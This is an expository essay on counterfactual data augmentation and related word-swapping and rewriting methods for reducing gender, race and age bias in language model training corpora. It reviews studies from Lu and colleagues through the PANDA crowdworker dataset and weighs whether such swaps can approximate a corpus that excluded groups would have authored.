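# Counterfactual data augmentation as a substitute for fairly authored text

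## Who wrote the corpus, and what fair authorship would mean

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the text on which a language model trains. Its users copy a body of text (a corpus), swap the words in the copy that mark a person's sex, race or other group, leave the rest unchanged, and train the model on both versions. For example, "The doctor ran because he is late" is paired with "The doctor ran because she is late". *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which gives this example, introduced the method under that name to stop models from tying occupations to one sex.

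People with power wrote most of the laws, canons and reference works that models learn from, often about people who had none. If counterfactual data augmentation can put groups on equal terms in a text by swapping the words that refer to them, perhaps it could also, more ambitiously, replace the text that the excluded people never got to write. Whether it can depends on what a model learns from its corpus and what the corpus is missing.

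### Associations and norms

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. At each position in the corpus, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. The penalty for each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that word. At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is about 0.7, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 4.6. Over many words, these adjustments move the model towards the patterns of its corpus, regardless of whether the sentences are true or who wrote them.

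A model picks up associations this way, meaning statistical links between a group term and other words. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a model gives "doctor" a log-probability of −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", which makes "doctor" about 5% more likely after the male pronoun. "Nurse" is about 2% more likely after the female pronoun. Such links need not match the facts. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) describe "reporting bias", which means that how often writers mention a kind of situation does not necessarily match how often it occurs.

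A norm is a rule about what people ought to do or may expect, such as "A wife owes her husband obedience." A corpus can state a norm outright, in a sermon or a statute, or convey it implicitly, in novels where disobedient wives end badly. Counting words is a poor way to find norms, because a text can mention husbands and wives equally often and still give one of them all the commands and the other all the duties. Norms and associations do overlap, and Stańczak and Augenstein use "stereotype" both for the traits that writers ascribe to a gender and for traditional roles that reflect social norms. But a method could even out the associations in a corpus and leave its norms largely unchanged.

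### How unequal authorship enters a corpus

The earliest loss from a corpus occurs before any text exists, when people are kept from writing or speaking on the record. Klein's *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* points to the archives of slavery, which hold scarcely any first-hand accounts by enslaved people because the structures of power that enslaved them also controlled who was authorised to write. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text, including Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debate. No woman took a seat in that Parliament until 1919, so women appear in nineteenth-century Hansard almost entirely as people whom men discussed.

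People who could write still needed a publisher. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by the publisher Lee & Low Books in which Black people made up 5% of the American book industry. It also cites figures Gabriel Arana published in 2018, in which racial minorities made up 17% of newsroom staff but 37% of the population. These figures cover recent gatekeepers, not the number of manuscripts they rejected. Exclusion also varied greatly by genre. Women wrote at least 50 of the 126 British novels from the late 1830s examined in *What Library Digitization Leaves Out* (Riddell and Bassett, 2020), but none of the statutes from that period.

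Then somebody has to keep the book and scan it. The best-documented case is HathiTrust, a consortium in which research libraries pool their digitised books. The University of California supplied about a quarter of HathiTrust's 17.6 million volumes. The university's own account of the early years describes "shelf clearing", in which staff took every volume off a shelf in order and sent it to Google's scanning centre, skipping shelves whose books were too large for the equipment. Libraries had already selected the authors when they decided what to acquire, which is why Klein holds that HathiTrust reflects the collecting preferences of major research libraries rather than literary production as a whole.

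Using exhaustive lists of novels first published in the British Isles, Riddell and Bassett took every novel from 1838 and a random sample from 1836, then looked for a scan of each first edition in HathiTrust, Google Books, the Internet Archive and the British Library. They found scans for 92% of the novels by men and 78% of those by women. Among novels whose author's gender is known, single-volume novels by women, the less prestigious format, were the least likely to have a scan, at 68%. The cause is uncertain. Within the British Library, which by law received a copy of everything published, an author's gender did not predict whether a single-volume novel had a scan. This is weak evidence that the gap comes from which books libraries collected rather than which ones they scanned.

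The skew is modest. Riddell and Bassett estimate that 200 novels drawn from these digital libraries would include about 74 by women, compared with 79 in a fair draw from everything published. For fiction of this period, at least, libraries distorted the record much less than Parliament did by admitting no women.

Language models are trained on books from these libraries. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a training set of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes over 130,000 books that its compilers found through HathiTrust's catalogue. Nearly all of the 1913 model's corpus (97.7%) comes from *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a release of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library's collections.

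Developers make the last selection. Raw web text is full of boilerplate and spam, so they run it through a quality filter, a program that scores each page and removes some or all of the low-scoring pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The filter is a classifier trained to tell random web pages from Wikipedia articles, e-books and web pages popular on Reddit, and it scores text by how closely it resembles the second group. They ran it over 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and compared each school's average score with facts about the surrounding area.

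Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. Each effect is small: a rise of one percentage point goes with either a doubling of local home values or a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the effects add up to a large gap between a wealthy, educated city district and a poor rural one, although the regression explains only about 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones. Subject matter affected scores far more than geography did. Among opinion pieces, those on Trump and the presidential election scored some 35 points above those on food. Pieces with a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 points lower, which may be the most worrying result, since personal testimony is usually in the first person. The filter did not separate factually reliable news outlets from unreliable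 ones.

Later work qualifies these findings but does not refute them. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves. The quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but a country's GDP had no significant relationship to its pages' scores. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open training corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that the filters that reduce harmful text also make groups vulnerable to discrimination scarcer in the data.

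Missing text can be recovered at only some of these points. An unscanned novel may still be on a shelf, and a web page that a filter removed is still in the raw crawl. But when people were forbidden to write, there is no text to recover.

### What CDA changes

Lu and colleagues define the method formally. Let $D$ be a dataset of texts $x$, each with a correct answer $y$ for whatever task the model is learning, and let $c$ be the swap. The augmented dataset is

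$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

The gender-swapped copy keeps the original's answer. If "he" refers to the doctor in one version, "she" refers to the doctor in the other, so a model trained on both has less reason to let gender influence its answer. Plain language modelling has no separate answer to keep, so the copies are added to the corpus. Developers can swap words using a list or have a trained model rewrite whole passages.

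Counterfactually-augmented data is a different technique from CDA, despite the similar name. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the verdicts of film reviews with as few edits as possible. One editor changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Training on such edits teaches a classifier which words the verdict depends on. CDA instead changes the group term and keeps the answer the same, to teach the model that the group term should not affect the answer. The two techniques are easy to confuse in a literature search, but evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

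*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) makes a distinction that helps show what CDA leaves unchanged. It separates the person a text is about, the person it addresses, and the person who wrote it. Gender balance can differ widely among the three. In the paper's training data, the Wikipedia text has about ten million examples about men and one million about women, while the Yelp reviews, which are labeled by the writer's gender instead, are split evenly.

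The difference also shows up in the wording. When Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the writer's gender, it was right 78% of the time about writers but only 47% of the time about the people written about, no better than chance. The separation is imperfect, since a classifier trained on the gender of the person written about was still right about writers 68% of the time. They also criticise the word lists common in earlier research on gender bias for conflating the three roles.

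CDA changes who a sentence is about, but not who wrote it. In the earlier example of the rule about obedience, the swap adds "A husband owes his wife obedience." The two sentences now treat husbands and wives alike, but both still come from a writer who thinks one spouse should obey the other. A woman of the period who could publish might have agreed with him, reversed the rule, or written that neither spouse owes the other obedience. Swapping "husband" and "wife" cannot produce that last sentence.

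Dinan and colleagues imagine an ideal world in which texts describing men, women and people of other genders would differ in little besides pronouns, names and the like. A corpus whose gendered words had been swapped well could come close to that. But the ideal concerns only how people are described, so a corpus could meet it even if the same small class of men wrote every word.

### Three readings of fair authorship

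The fairly authored corpus is the hypothetical corpus that would exist if access to writing, publishing, lawmaking and preservation had been fair. This definition depends heavily on what "fair" means, and people who find the idea attractive may mean quite different things by it.

Fair authorship may mean that each group has written a share of the corpus in proportion to its numbers. An advantage of this definition is that the shares can be counted. Women came fairly close to their share of British novels in the 1830s but contributed nothing to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, so the shares would have to hold in law and scripture as well as in fiction. Even then, they would reveal little about the conditions under which people wrote. A woman who wrote what a publisher expected of women would still count toward women's share. In *Disembodied Machine Learning*, Waseem, Lulz and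 colleagues (2021) make a related objection to calls for more diverse data. They argue that adding data without asking whom it embodies, and how, is unlikely to make models more just.

Fair authorship may also mean equal access to writing. Everyone would have the same chance to learn to write, to publish, to take part in making the law and to have their work kept, even if some groups ended up writing more than others. This is closest to the definition, but equal access is hard to pin down. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but as Gururangan and colleagues note, a gender imbalance among its editors has persisted despite efforts to close it. Either access to Wikipedia is already equal and the gap is a matter of choice, or access has to include free time, schooling and a tolerable reception from other editors. The second answer seems more plausible, and it means that equal access to writing requires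 considerable equality in everything else.

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that fair authorship requires a society in which power was fair. Such a society would have had different laws and disputes, so its corpus would differ from ours in content as well as authorship. Klein holds that "There is no outside of unequal power". If that is right, no library holds even a sample of what such a society would have written, and nobody could check a reconstruction against it. The corpus would also contain no slave codes and no abolitionist arguments against them, so a model trained only on it would learn about neither.

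The developers of CDA set out to mitigate bias, not to reconstruct the text that fair authorship would have produced. Lu and colleagues wanted to break associations between gendered and gender-neutral words. Kaushik and colleagues describe the later extension to languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, by Zmigrod and others, as a way of mitigating gender stereotypes. Lu and colleagues' evaluation fits this aim. They measured how far the gap between "he" and "she" sentences had shrunk, and how accurate the model remained on the original, unswapped text. Someone trying to recover a lost corpus could hardly use accuracy on the original text as a measure, because that text is what is in doubt. Reconstruction is a test that outsiders apply to CDA, which could fail it under all three readings and still mitigate bias as its developers intended.

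## Swapping words by list, grammar rule and name

Lu and colleagues' definition of CDA does not specify how the swap works, and the quality of the added text depends on that. Since 2018, researchers have improved the swap mostly by finding kinds of sentences that the existing rules spoil and writing new rules for them.

Lu and colleagues start with the naive swap, which uses only a list of word pairs. A program replaces every listed word with its partner, so "king" becomes "queen" and "queen" becomes "king". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the method for *It's All in the Name*, count 124 pairs on the list. In their example, the method adds "the man cleaned the kitchen" as a counterpart to "the woman cleaned the kitchen".

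Most of the pairs are family terms, titles and job names with a feminine ending. Some are poorly matched. The list pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", although a matron never had a governor's powers. Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticise the pair "manager" and "manageress". "Manager" now covers both sexes, so a program that swaps it for "manageress" teaches the model that a plain "manager" is a man. Words like "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no partner, and a list of male–female pairs leaves out people who are neither.

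### Pronouns that do two jobs

Swapping words by a list that gives each word one replacement fails on "Her teacher was proud of her", because "her" is both a possessive and an object pronoun, while the masculine uses "his" for the first and "him" for the second. Pairing "her" with "him" produces "Him teacher was proud of him", and pairing it with "his" produces "His teacher was proud of his".

Lu and colleagues' grammar-aware swap checks each word's part of speech before swapping it. In "Her teacher was proud of her", the first "her" is tagged as a possessive and becomes "his", while the second is tagged as an object and becomes "him". In the other direction, "him" always becomes "her", but "his" should become "hers" rather than "her" in a sentence like "The choice was his". Hall Maudslay and colleagues count this mismatch among the remaining faults of word pairs.

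### Exempting people with names

The naive swap also turns "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore leave a gendered word unswapped if it refers to the same person as a proper name. This was easy to do in their main training data, which came with labels grouping all the expressions for one person or thing.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), which arrived at gender swapping independently, describes another way to keep names from clashing with pronouns. Its method anonymises names consistently within each document before the swap. Crowdworkers supplied the word list by rewriting gendered phrases for the opposite sex.

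Lu and colleagues tested their swap mainly on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. A coreference model scores each possible link, such as the one between "doctor" and "he". They wrote 20 template sentences such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late", filled them with a list of occupations, and made a "she" version of each. Their measure of occupation bias amounts to

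$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(s(t, o, \text{he}) - s(t, o, \text{she})\Big)\right|,$$

where $O$ is the set of occupations, $T$ the set of templates and $s$ the model's score for the link between the occupation and the pronoun. In words: take the average gap between "he" and "she" for each occupation, ignore its sign, and average over the occupations.

They trained one model on 2,408 documents, then trained it again with grammar-aware copies added. Bias fell from 3.00 to 1.03, and F1 on the original, unswapped test documents went from 67.20 to 67.40. F1 combines the share of the model's links that are right with the share of the right links it finds. Results were similar for a second model, with bias falling from 2.95 to 0.93 and F1 from 69.10 to 69.02. Without the copies, bias grew during training as the model's errors shrank, so the model seems to have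 been learning the bias from the corpus.

The swap removed about two-thirds of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy, but the test is narrow because its templates are short, contain no names, and differ only by the kind of swap that produced the training copies.

A smaller experiment with a language model shows why that matters. The naive swap cut bias by 85% and the grammar-aware swap by only 46%, but this doesn't show that grammar is unimportant. The templates used to measure bias don't penalize errors like "King Elizabeth", and the grammar-aware swap may have left more of the original pattern in the text because it exempts named people. The naive swap also did slightly less damage to the model's predictions, which Lu and colleagues attribute to chance, since only about 7,579 sentences in the corpus contained a gendered word.

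### What the exemption does to the counts

Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that exempting named people can backfire. Their example is "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". The grammar-aware swap does not change "he" because it corefers with "Tom", so the copy repeats the sentence and the corpus then contains the stereotype twice.

Exempting sentences about named people from swapping can strengthen an association, though repeating those sentences may not do so on its own, since the rest of the corpus doubles too. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences with "he" and 50 with "she", and 40% of each concern named people. Ten of the "he" sentences mention an executive, all of them named men. After augmentation, the 40 exempt "he" sentences appear twice, the other 60 appear once with "he" and once with "she", and the 30 "she" sentences without named people gain a "he" version. Of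 the resulting 170 sentences with "he", 20 mention an executive. That share has risen from 10% to about 12%, while the "she" sentences still mention no executives.

If there had been equal numbers of men and women at the start, the share would have stayed at 10%. The objection is therefore strongest where men outnumber women and writers name the people they admire, as in an encyclopedia. Even where the association does not grow stronger, the exemption leaves it uncorrected.

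### Replacing documents instead of copying them

Copying also gives the corpus unusual word counts. Each neutral word in a text occurs again in the copy, so almost every word in the augmented corpus occurs an even number of times. Almost none occurs exactly once, whereas many words in ordinary text do.

The vocabulary is also too small for the length. Under Heaps' law, an empirical rule, a text of $N$ words contains roughly $V = KN^{\beta}$ different words, where $K$ and $\beta$ depend on the language and the kind of text. With $\beta = 0.5$, doubling the length of a corpus should multiply its vocabulary by about 1.4. Adding a swapped copy doubles the length but introduces hardly any new words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues admit that the effect on a model is hard to predict, but they prefer not to break the assumptions behind the training algorithms.

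They propose counterfactual data substitution (CDS) instead. The program gives each document a 50% chance of being replaced with its swapped version and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The choice applies to the whole document, so that a character's sex doesn't change partway through a story.

CDS balances a corpus only on average. If a rare word occurs in four documents, all about men, the coin has a one in eight chance of landing the same way every time, which leaves the word tied to a single gender. But CDS keeps the corpus the same length, which helps when a developer wants to swap several attributes. With CDA, each additional swap doubles the corpus, so ten swaps would make it 1,024 times as long. In Hall Maudslay and colleagues' tests of direct bias, CDS scored better than CDA in 80% of the comparisons they counted, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

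The coin toss is essential because swapping every sentence and discarding the originals would only reverse the stereotypes in the corpus, attaching the old ones about women to men. A developer could do this with *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness in language processing, which offers a one-sided CDA that discards the original sentences as well as a two-sided CDA that keeps them.

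### Matching the names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swap names. They took the 2,500 most frequent first names for each sex from US Social Security Administration records, which cover births after 1879, and paired each with a fixed name of the other sex. "Queen Elizabeth" can then become a king with a man's name, and the passage stays grammatical without an exemption, though no such king may have existed.

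A name's partner should be about as common as the name and about as exclusive to one sex. Matching on frequency alone might pair "Taylor", which both sexes use, with "John", so a male Taylor would become John and still be a man. Matching on exclusiveness alone might pair "James" with "Sybil", which is so rare that its new masculine contexts would outnumber its old feminine ones, and the model would learn it as another masculine name.

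To satisfy both conditions, they plot each name as a point. One coordinate is the number of people of the name's usual sex who have it, and the other is the number of people of the opposite sex. They then look for the one-to-one pairing $\sigma$ with the smallest total distance,

$$\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{2500} \lVert m_i - f_{\sigma(i)} \rVert,$$

where $m_i$ is a male name's point and $f_{\sigma(i)}$ its partner's.

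Pairing the closest names first does not always give the smallest total distance. Suppose two male names are at 0 and 3 on a line and two female names are at 2 and 5. The closest pair is 3 and 2, at a distance of 1, but matching them leaves 0 with 5, for a total of 6. Pairing 0 with 2 and 3 with 5 gives a total of 4. The Hungarian method, an algorithm that Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the smallest total without trying every combination. A separate program determines whether "Rose" or "Mark" is a name or an ordinary word in a given sentence.

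To see what the swaps achieved, they trained word embeddings on swapped and unswapped versions of Gigaword, a large collection of news text, and of Wikipedia. A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. One of their tests compares male and female first names by how close they lie to career words and to family words. For each name $w$, let

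$$s(w) = \text{average similarity to career words} - \text{average similarity to family words}.$$

The test score $d$ is the average of $s$ over the male names minus its average over the female names, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the names. A score of 0 means no difference, and the maximum is 2. Two other tests use words such as "he" and "sister" instead of names, and compare the arts with mathematics and with science. The scores on Gigaword were:

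| Treatment of the corpus | Arts–maths | Arts–sciences | Career–family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| CDA, naive swap | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| CDS, grammar-aware swap | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| CDS, with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 |

The naive swap halved the arts–maths score but did not lower the career–family score. The career–family test represents gender by first names such as "John" and "Amy", which the naive swap does not change, so "John" still appears in all the same sentences about executives. Swapping the names as well lowered the career–family score only to 1.45, which is still a strong association. The reductions were smaller on Wikipedia, where swapping names under CDS lowered the arts–maths score from 1.64 to 1.05.

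### Indirect bias

An embedding can do well on such tests and still contain indirect bias, in which words that are not themselves gendered are linked according to a gender stereotype. For example, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he" but still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and other jobs that people associate with women.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, devised a test for this. They examined two methods that work on the embedding instead of the corpus. Both methods define a word's gender bias as $\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$, its projection on the line from "she" to "he", and are designed to bring it to zero for neutral words.

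Gonen and Goldberg removed words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from the untreated embedding. The male list included "burly" and "rookie", and the female list "petite" and "sassy". They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 1,000 words into two groups by their closeness in the treated embedding, with no information about gender. If the treatment had removed the bias, the groups should match the male and female lists for only about half the words. They matched for 92.5% of the words after one treatment method, compared with 99.9% before it, and for 85.6% after the other, compared with 100%.

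In a second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict which gender the other 4,000 had leaned towards before treatment. It was right 88.9% of the time for the first method and 96.5% for the second. Both methods had moved words relative to "he" and "she" but left the distances between neutral words largely unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg argue that these distances matter more in practice than the link to the pronouns. A program that screens job applications can favour men even if "he" never appears in them, by using other words associated with men.

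These results concern edited embeddings, whereas CDA changes the text before training. In principle CDA could do better, because if "nurse" and "receptionist" were close only because both appear near "she", swapping half the occurrences of "she" should weaken the link. Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran an adapted version of the test and found that CDA without name swapping does not remove indirect bias either, but that adding name swapping removes part of it. Under CDS with names, their measure of how cleanly the words separate by gender fell by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. Giving the same 5,000 names to an embedding-editing method reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list alone does not explain the improvement.

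Even after swapping, a classifier could still recover the former gender association of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia. Not all of this is a fault, since, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out, "engineer" and "car" may belong together for reasons that have little to do with gender. But a swap changes only the words on its lists, so the other words around "nurse" remain as the original writers chose them.

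### Languages in which every word must agree

English makes swapping unusually easy. In Spanish, articles and adjectives take the gender of the noun they go with, so changing one word spoils the others. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use this sentence:

*El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.* (The German engineer is very skilled.)

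A word list that swaps only the noun in *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* produces the ungrammatical *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*. The correct version, *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, changes four of the six words. Hebrew marks gender on verbs as well, so rules for Spanish do not carry over.

Their program works in four steps:

1. It analyses the sentence, recording which words depend on which, the dictionary form of each word, and tags such as "masculine, singular".
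2. It changes the tag of the chosen noun, here from masculine to feminine.
3. It works out which other tags have to change as a result.
4. It generates the new form of each affected word from the dictionary form and the new tag, so *experto* with a feminine tag becomes *experta*.

The third step is the difficult one. Zmigrod and colleagues use a Markov random field, a model that scores a whole set of tags by multiplying together scores for its parts:

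$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{n} \phi_k(t_k) \times \prod_{\text{links } k \to h} \psi(t_k, t_h).$$

Here $t_k$ is the tag of word $k$, and a link $k \to h$ joins each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The factor $\psi$ is high when two linked words have compatible tags, and it also depends on their parts of speech and the kind of link. The model learns $\psi$ from sentences with grammatical labels. The factor $\phi_k$ equals $\alpha$ if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if the tag changes. Because $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the model changes a tag only when doing so raises the $\psi$ factors enough to outweigh the loss of $\alpha$.

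Consider just *ingeniera* and the adjective *alemán*. Keeping the adjective masculine scores $\alpha\,\psi(\text{masc}, \text{fem})$, and making it feminine scores $\psi(\text{fem}, \text{fem})$. The adjective changes if

$$\frac{\psi(\text{fem}, \text{fem})}{\psi(\text{masc}, \text{fem})} > \alpha.$$

Zmigrod and colleagues set $\log \alpha = 1$, so $\alpha$ is about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural. This ratio should be far higher for Spanish, because its adjectives agree with their nouns almost without exception. For example, *alemán* becomes *alemana* with a feminine noun.

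The same formula explains the method's main failure. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* (he is an engineer and a writer), both nouns refer to one man, but the model has no coreference information to show this. Nouns joined by "and" often differ in gender, as in "a man and a woman", so the ratio is close to 1 and *escritor* can stay masculine when *ingeniero* changes.

To test the program, native speakers prepared correct swaps of 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. Excluding the noun it had deliberately changed, the program produced the right word form 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures somewhat overstate its ability to make changes, because many words need none. Of the tags that should have changed, it found 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. If its misses were independent, it would get a Spanish sentence with three words to change entirely right only about 40%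 of the time. Of the changes it made, 93% were correct in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Simple hand-written rules were more precise but missed about half of the necessary changes in Spanish and more in Hebrew.

Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without swapped copies. Training on naive copies, which swap the noun but leave the words around it unchanged, led the Spanish model to give the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* a higher probability than the correct *El ingeniero bueno*. Their own method, which also repairs the surrounding grammar, though imperfectly, reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. It generally harmed grammar less than the naive swap did, except in Hebrew.

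A large language model can now do much of this work, but people still need to check its output. Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025), in *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, applied the idea to Ukrainian, in which past-tense verbs also change with gender. They started with 1,513 sentences containing job titles, 83% of them masculine and 3.8% feminine. They gave each sentence to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions, worked examples and a random choice of Ukrainian names. Sixteen native speakers reviewed the output, accepting 58.5% of the swaps unchanged, correcting 37.6% and rejecting 3.9% as too complex or ambiguous. The errors included broken agreement, mishandled plural titles, and feminine job titles that do not exist.

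Nahurna and Romanyshyn then used the corrected sentences to train a program that finds names, job titles and similar items in text. With these sentences added to its training data, the program found 80% of feminine titles, up from 69%, but 59% of masculine titles, down from 64%. They suggest the changed gender balance and the larger training set as possible causes. Overall accuracy on job titles rose on swapped test sentences and fell on the originals, where most titles are masculine.

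The Ukrainian case is unusual because the swap adds words that were largely missing from written Ukrainian. Before a 2019 spelling reform set out rules for feminine job titles, writers seldom used them and often called a woman by the masculine title. A fairly authored corpus would presumably contain many more feminine titles, so in this respect the swap brings the existing corpus closer to a fairly authored one.

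### Singular "they"

The methods so far swap male and female references. Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023), in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, extend swapping to people who go by "they". Their work is on grammar correction programs, which can harm these people by changing "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists", or "I asked Alex their phone number" to "I asked Alex his phone number".

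The model needs examples in which "they" clearly means one person. English text already has plenty of plural "they", so replacing every "he" and "she" with "they" would not help much. Lund and colleagues therefore use a coreference program to group the expressions that refer to each person, and swap the pronouns only if the group contains a singular noun or name. They then correct the verbs that go with the pronouns, so "she is" becomes "they are". They replace "himself" and "herself" with "themself" rather than "themselves", since it is more clearly singular.

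They fine-tuned a grammar corrector on 2.2 million sentences, with and without 50,000 such swaps. They then made "they" versions of 195 test sentences and checked them by hand. Without the swaps, the corrector scored 5.86 percentage points lower on the "they" versions than on the originals. With the swaps, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, while accuracy on a larger test set hardly changed. A linguist counted the corrections that made the person plural, gave them a gendered pronoun, or replaced "themself" with "themselves". The corrector made 32 such corrections without the swaps and 8 with them.

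Male–female swaps, by contrast, had no measurable effect on this corrector, because it already treated "he" and "she" sentences almost equally. The gap was 0.71 points before and 0.55 after, well within the variation between training runs. The benefit of swapping thus depends on how rare the added form was in the original data. Lund and colleagues left newer pronouns such as "ze" and "xe" for later work.

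### Fixed rules in recent systems

Rule-based swaps remain in use in 2026, sometimes for purposes other than enlarging a corpus. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, use one in reinforcement learning, where a separate reward model scores a language model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They want the language model to give equally good advice to, say, a male and a female patient when sex is irrelevant to the question. But the reward model may score an answer differently depending on the patient's sex. So they take the answers to the man's question, swap the gendered words by fixed rules, and score them alongside the answers to the woman's question, as if all of them had been written for her. Any remaining difference in scores should come from the advice itself. Fixed rules work well here because they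 leave the other wording unchanged, whereas a model that rewrote the answer might also improve it.

Words for other attributes, such as age, do not come in pairs. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a method that keeps the word list but has a language model choose from it. To change the age in "The young researcher presented innovative findings", the model receives about two dozen candidates, including "elderly", "wrinkled" and "oldmen", and instructions to pick the one that best fits the grammar and context. The worked example in the instructions uses "senior", because "senior researcher" is a natural professional term. The term is natural because it usually refers to rank, so the new sentence may no longer be about age.

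## Rewriting passages with trained models

A word list always swaps a word for the same partner, regardless of what the word means in context. The list that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and "masters" with "mistresses". When Tokpo and Calders applied it to professional biographies in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), one man ended up with a "Spinster of Science" and another with "Mistresses of Architecture". The list also lacks "himself" and "herself", so the swap changed a programmer's name from Laura to Anthony but left "teaching herself some Python" unchanged.

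Racial terms are even harder to replace. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, point out that "black" and "white" often refer to colours, so a program that replaces them everywhere can turn "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt". Some makers of rule-based tools have therefore left both words out.

A rewriting model does not need a fixed counterpart for each word. Its developers train it on pairs of passages so that it learns to turn an original into a version about someone from another group. Few such pairs existed, and the methods below differ mainly in how they obtain them. Depending on the source of the pairs, the rewrites may reflect the judgment of people who wrote the examples or whatever a model has learned from the same unequal text that needs correcting.

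### Rewrites by crowdworkers

Qian and colleagues paid people to write the pairs. Over five months, 524 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, produced 98,583 of them, a dataset called PANDA. The originals came from books, Wikipedia, film reviews and collections of test questions for language models. A program first ranked the passages by how densely they mention people, using a list of 785 demographic terms and a tool that recognises names. Each passage then went through three stages, with a different worker at each:

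1. The first worker marks the words that reveal someone's gender, race or age.
2. The second chooses from a menu which group each marked word refers to. The menu has three options for gender (man, woman, non-binary or underspecified), six for race, taken from the US Census, and five for age.
3. The third receives one marked word and a target group, and rewrites the passage so that every reference to that person fits the new group.

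About 70% of the rewrites change gender, 15% race and 15% age. Gender changes are the most common because English marks gender on pronouns, which occur often, while writers mention race and age only occasionally.

The third worker has to make choices that the instructions don't settle. If asked to make "Malcolm" African American, some workers might keep the name because they assume he is already Black, and others might replace it. Qian and colleagues accepted both answers. One worker, asked to change the age of a character's parents, turned them into "young adult parents", a phrase few novelists would use. Even so, when several workers rewrote the same sentence, about 74% of the versions matched the most common one exactly.

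Qian and colleagues worried that workers would do worse at rewriting passages about groups they did not belong to. They saw few cases of this but did not check systematically. For 47% of the rewrites, the worker did not report their race. Of the rest, about 73% came from people who identified solely as white and 4% from people who identified solely as Black.

A more diverse set of workers might have made less difference than one would expect, because the instructions told everyone to stay as close to the original meaning as possible. A Black worker who thought a passage would read quite differently if its main character were Black was not supposed to write that version. The workers chose names and pronouns, but hardly ever what the passage was about or how it portrayed its characters.

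Four experts then checked a sample of 300 pairs. They found incomplete or incorrect rewrites in 25.7%, most often because a worker had missed a pronoun in a long passage, as in "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". The rewrite changed a fact about the world in 44.7%, for example by turning Queen Victoria into King Victor.

### From the examples to a model

Qian and colleagues used these pairs to fine-tune BART, a model with 406 million parameters that takes in one text and outputs another. BART had already learned English from ordinary, unaltered text. The input consists of the word to change, the target group, a separator and the passage. From this the model learns

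$$P(\tilde{s} \mid s, w, a),$$

the probability of a rewrite $\tilde{s}$ given the passage $s$, the word $w$ and the target group $a$.

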